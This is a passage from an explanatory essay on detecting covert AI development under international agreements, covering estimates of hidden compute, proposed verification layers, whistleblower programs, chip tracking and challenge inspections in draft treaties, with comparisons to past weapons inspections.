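The comparison no longer holds once the research succeeds. A germ culture has to be kept alive and physically carried, but a new training method may fit on a few pages, and anyone who receives it can pass on copies for free. Khan's electronic weapon designs posed the same problem because they could also be copied.

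Better methods could eventually shrink the large projects too. Alexander thinks that agreements between governments that distrust each other will become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide that many computers. Centrifuges similarly shrank uranium enrichment plants when they replaced the huge diffusion plants. But a centrifuge plant still needed tons of uranium, while nobody knows how little compute a dangerous AI might one day need.

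### How much could a government hide?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) gives one of the few numerical answers. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, which it calls "Plan A", but does not predict that events will follow it.

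A supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the agreement without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China begins a year ahead and organizes the diversion well, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million. At roughly $18,000 each, the average price in the Supermicro case, 1.5 million of them would cost about $27 billion, though chips will probably be cheaper by then.

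"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and American analysts might have plenty of hints about diverted chips without meeting it. They had hints about contacts between Syria and North Korea for years before they found the reactor. The estimate also covers only what China could acquire, and doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Running 1.5 million H100s would take about 2 gigawatts. Newer chips would need much less for the same computing power, but probably still hundreds of megawatts, whether at one site or spread over many.

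Summaries of the plan tend to give a single number. Alexander, who helped write Plan A but is not one of its authors, says that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% hidden, slightly above the top of the supplement's range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. Their figure describes where chips are now and doesn't show how many a determined government could move.

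The smuggling estimates suggest that the Plan A range depends heavily on good enforcement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, while public allegations covered fewer than 300,000. The remaining 360,000 or more would have been about 1.6% of the world's compute, which is above the top of the range. Plan A assumes much stricter controls than existed then, but its range covers only one year of preparation, and a country might also have older chips that nobody had recorded.

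The plan argues that the world could tolerate a hidden project of this size for some time. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful AI research has around 100 million, 200 times as many. The plan treats compute as a main driver of progress, so the hidden project falls further behind each year. By Alexander's account, the plan's calculations put the time it would need to gain a decisive advantage at more than a decade.

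Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They have asked other researchers to improve the analysis.

Critics mostly attack the assumption that compute will remain the bottleneck. One reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably find a much more efficient learning algorithm that could make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Plan A might worsen this problem because it requires AI companies to publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the plan, imagines companies discovering an AI design that keeps learning while it works, and calls the published breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert project.

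The authors accept that new ideas would go straight to hidden projects. They propose slowing algorithmic progress, letting the monitored data centers keep growing, and steering research toward improvements that are hard to copy or that only help developers with a lot of compute. Another reader agreed that hidden projects would struggle, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, secret research on a few chips matters much less than Barnett's count suggests, but experts have not settled the question.

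A small share of the world's AI chips could also provide a large capability. By one very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, 1.5 million H100s could perform at least as many operations per second as 1.5 million human brains. If someone found a way to use those chips as efficiently as a brain uses its own hardware, it would matter little that the rest of the world had a hundred times more chips.

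A hidden AI might still need factories, robots or weapons before it gave its owner much power over other countries, and satellites can detect those being built. But that warning would come late, and other governments would have to act on it against an opponent that already had the AI.

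## How do proposed AI agreements plan to find hidden projects?

In most of the weapons cases, intelligence agencies, suppliers or insiders gave the first clue, and inspectors confirmed it later if they could get in. Recent proposals try to make all of these sources part of an AI agreement from the start. Baker and colleagues describe checks that could support many different rules. A more drastic proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the full text of a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

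### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and then set out six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each should be able to expose a large violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they compute, for confidential analysis | The suspect state may have designed or made the chips |
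| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, which verifiers compare with the declared work | The estimates are rough, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees get a safe way to report violations, and reasons to do so | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
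| Interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until engineers have solved a list of problems and other experts have tried to break the solutions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

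These devices also work best on chips that verifiers can reach. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or building chips that stop working without a valid license. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a careful violator could put a data center underground or underwater. But hiding a data center this way would require more help, and employees of the few companies that have built underwater data centers could reveal the project.

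Until the technology matures, finding a hidden project would therefore depend mostly on people and spies, as it did with weapons.

### Getting insiders to talk

Large AI projects have many potential informants. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these leave out most of the builders, suppliers and accountants. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three human layers would be, because a government could confine the secret to a small, vetted and closely watched group. The Soviet Union did this at its virus institute, where only 30 of 4,200 employees officially knew that the work was offensive.

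One proposed agreement includes a whistleblower program. An employee under surveillance cannot safely report anything by phone or computer, so the agreement would require companies to send relevant staff regularly to an office that the verifiers control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. At the office, employees would read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true.

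An employee could then expose a violation without knowing there was one. For example, a technician who remembers a cluster running all spring would notice if it had been declared idle for that period. Soviet biologists had no such chance. But the method only reaches people on the list of relevant staff, and a state would leave off anyone working on a wholly secret project. Verifiers could look for missing names by comparing the list with publications and social media.

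The draft treaty is weaker on interviews, because it lets a researcher's home state oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". Governments with something to hide have long had officials sit in on interviews, which is why the US National Research Council recommended confidential ones.

The draft offers insiders more protection than nuclear safeguards do. Parties would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit. They could not punish whistleblowers or enforce contracts that forbid reporting. The draft cites two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law admits up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

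Both laws helped people who could already leave their country. Leaving was the hard part for Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected during a business trip, and for Chang Hsien-yi, whom the CIA brought out of Taiwan. A government that is breaking the treaty is unlikely to give travel papers to an engineer who is about to expose it, so safe routes out would probably still depend on foreign intelligence agencies.

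Offering rewards such as money or asylum also encourages people to invent stories. Curveball, the informant whose false claims helped mislead the United States about Iraq's weapons, was seeking asylum. Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only after someone had independently confirmed their claims. This is sensible for money, but an honest informant may be in danger and need asylum before anyone can check the story.

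If AI systems replace most of the engineers, there will be fewer people to recruit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheating state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

### Receiving a tip and checking it

Before 1991 the IAEA avoided working with intelligence agencies, and the governments that suspected Iraq told it nothing. The draft treaty would prevent this by creating an office to receive intelligence from member states. The treaty would leave the spying to governments. Baker and colleagues also prefer this approach, because states have decades of experience at it and would not want an international body spying on them.

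Governments do not always share intelligence promptly, even when there is a body to receive it. The United States waited years to tell the IAEA about Fordow, and told it about Syria's reactor only after the bombing. The draft makes sharing voluntary and gives governments another reason to withhold intelligence, because its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an American agency reported a suspected Chinese data center, China would see the report. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it does not specify whether this rule or the sharing rule takes priority when the informant is Chinese or American.

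The inspectorate would also need a way to test what governments tell it. The IAEA showed that the Niger documents were forged by comparing them with genuine letters, and its own plutonium samples gave it grounds to act on American photographs of North Korea. An AI inspectorate could compare a tip with chip sales, electricity records and construction permits. These are all easier to fake than an isotope ratio, so inspectors would often need to see the suspected building themselves.

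### Following the chips

The draft treaty is meant to narrow the search for hidden projects by moving chips to known places. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. States would register each chip's location and any serial number, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The draft's timetable is inconsistent, because under an appendix states are not expected to register the smallest of these clusters until the second year.

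Investigators would compare the register with several years of manufacturers' sales records to find what owners left out. They could also offer to buy chips, pose as smugglers, or visit factories that use suspicious amounts of power. The draft gives the example of checking every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data center.

Past weapons programs suggest that watching suppliers helps when a state depends on them. South Korea could not hide its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, but Iraq extracted some of its secret uranium from its own phosphate ore, so there was no foreign sale to find. MIRI thinks inspectors could account for nearly all new AI chips, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only one company, ASML, makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors would install cameras in the factories and count parts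 at each stage. But China is building its own supply chain, and a state could falsify the records of factories it controls.

The MIRI researcher who wrote the reply guesses that existing chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. That number should fall as chips wear out, but the researcher knows of no good estimate of how fast.

Chip controls would do less to stop research. MIRI estimates that they would have blocked only about a third of the recent improvements in algorithms. It has not settled how to define forbidden research or how to check for it. One promising idea is for inspectors to check the code of medium-sized training runs against a list of approved training techniques. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. In North Korea, evidence from glove boxes at a declared plant similarly revealed work that the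 country had left out of its declaration. A careful violator would keep new techniques off monitored chips, but would then have to test them on its hidden ones.

### Which IAEA tools carry over?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, whereas much of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" concerns whether to create such an agency. Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool in AI development and in computing hardware, then assessed how technically difficult it would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to do it, and how soon it could start.

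Three examples show the range of results:

- **A database of public information: high feasibility.** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports: medium feasibility.** AI companies already publish some safety information and could add more, but only if they choose to.
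- **Itemized inventories: low feasibility.** Data centers would list all their hardware confidentially, which requires an authority with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily people could introduce a tool, not how well it would find a hidden project. An inventory can show whether a declared data center has the chips it claims, but it can't reveal an undeclared one. Voluntary reports in the nuclear system are useful partly because states report their exports to other countries. Iran's unreported uranium, for example, became known after the supplier country confirmed the sale. In Krawec's version, AI companies report on themselves, so it would lose that advantage unless chip sellers and cloud providers also reported on their customers.

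The database is the most promising of the three for finding secret work. Journalists and researchers have found new nuclear buildings before the IAEA announced them, and a shared archive would help them do the same for data centers. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. More broadly, she recommends comparing public information with voluntary reports and inspectors' measurements, an approach that fits the weapons cases well.

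### Entering a suspected site

Under the draft treaty, a state could ask for a "challenge inspection" of any suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Such searches would have helped at Fallujah in 1991, where Iraq drove its calutron parts out the back while inspectors waited at the gate. Emptying a large data center in a day would be harder than moving those parts, although operators could delete its records.

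The main weakness is that an inspection would need the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. According to the draft, this procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The inspected country could also reject individual inspectors, and would face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year. By comparison, inspectors in Iraq carried out 968 inspections in less than four months before the 2003 war.

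In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They note that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. They propose letting unusual readings, such as unexplained power use, trigger inspections automatically. Governments would not have to make accusations, but there could be many false alarms. If a trigger flagged 59 sites in one country and only nine were real violations, inspectors limited to 20 visits a year would need three years to check all 59.

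Governments also have honest reasons to keep inspectors out. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a data center inspector could learn how quickly a country can expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the military. If the country refuses access to protect these secrets, other states have more doubt about its compliance and demand more access, which increases its fear of spying. That fear is reasonable, since American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

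Baker and colleagues reply that monitoring devices could report little more than whether a data center complies, and that the inspected side could examine the devices. Daley wants similar safeguards but says nobody knows whether they would hold up against a determined government. These safeguards would also be most useful at declared data centers, where both sides can prepare. At an undeclared site, inspectors have to look around before they know what is there.

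### Acting on unclear evidence

Many findings will have innocent explanations, so Baker and colleagues propose increasingly forceful responses. Verifiers would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious company or site more closely. If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to more intrusive checks, such as letting people read the code. In an extreme case, verifiers could demand that data centers shut down during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish.

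The early steps are worthwhile because similar requests helped inspectors explain most of the discrepancy in South Africa's uranium accounts. North Korea refused such requests, but inspectors learned something from the refusal too.

Under the draft treaty, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not resolve the complaint, the Executive Council could declare a violation, but again only if the United States and China agreed. The draft also permits a state to take "protective actions" alone, including sabotage and military strikes, on "credible evidence" of forbidden work. It calls these actions a last resort and requires a public explanation, but the council would review them only afterwards.

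Under these rules, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data center but not to bomb it. This is dangerous because intelligence can be wrong or planted, and many officials considered the evidence against Iraq credible in 2003. Requiring a state to request an inspection before using force, except in an emergency, would give the accused state a chance to offer an innocent explanation. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, since the Iraq war began after inspectors had already found an innocent explanation for Iraq's aluminum tubes.

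### Would the answer come in time?

Daley warns that catching a banned training run after developers have finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Weapons inspectors rarely faced such an extreme version of this problem. Iraq needed years to produce even a little enriched uranium, which could not be sent abroad electronically.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would then take:

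10²⁴ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

Such a run could finish before the accused state had given its explanation. But the draft deliberately sets this limit below the level it treats as dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster about 19 months, which would give spies and inspectors a better chance of finding it.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for four years, the 19-month project would take about a week. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but verifiers currently have less idea how to check this than any other part of the agreement. MIRI has discussed running a closely supervised project with as many chips as a hidden one might have, to learn how far a cheater could get. It has not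 endorsed the idea, because the supervised project could produce something dangerous.

### Inspecting a great power

Iraq admitted inspectors after losing a war, and Taiwan gave up its weapons work because it depended on American protection. Nobody has comparable power over the United States or China. When Russia obstructed visits to its military biological laboratories in the 1990s, the United States and Britain eventually stopped pressing for them.

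MIRI argues that leaders who understood the danger would accept very intrusive checks and threaten to destroy the data centers of any country that refused them. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". The argument depends on both governments sharing MIRI's view of superintelligence. A government that expected a lasting advantage from building it first would have a strong reason to cheat. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country also may not be believable.

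Reciprocal inspections have a better record between great powers. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, and in return Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. But both sides knew where these factories were, so the arrangement is a better precedent for monitoring declared data centers than for finding hidden ones.

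### Evaluators inside AI companies

The draft treaty would also place American and Chinese auditors inside organizations that might do forbidden research. MIRI compares them to the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. The closest existing arrangement is voluntary, with outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2026.

Evaluators who work inside a company may notice things that a visitor on a scheduled tour would miss. American scientists missed such things on their tours of Dimona. Worried employees could also come to trust these evaluators. But the companies invite them in, and a foreign government would have little reason to accept their word that the United States was complying. An international inspectorate would struggle to hire people with the same skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA inspectors' pay at $80,000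 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The evaluators also have access only to the company that invited them. They have no right to enter a government laboratory, demand a chip maker's sales records or visit an undeclared building.
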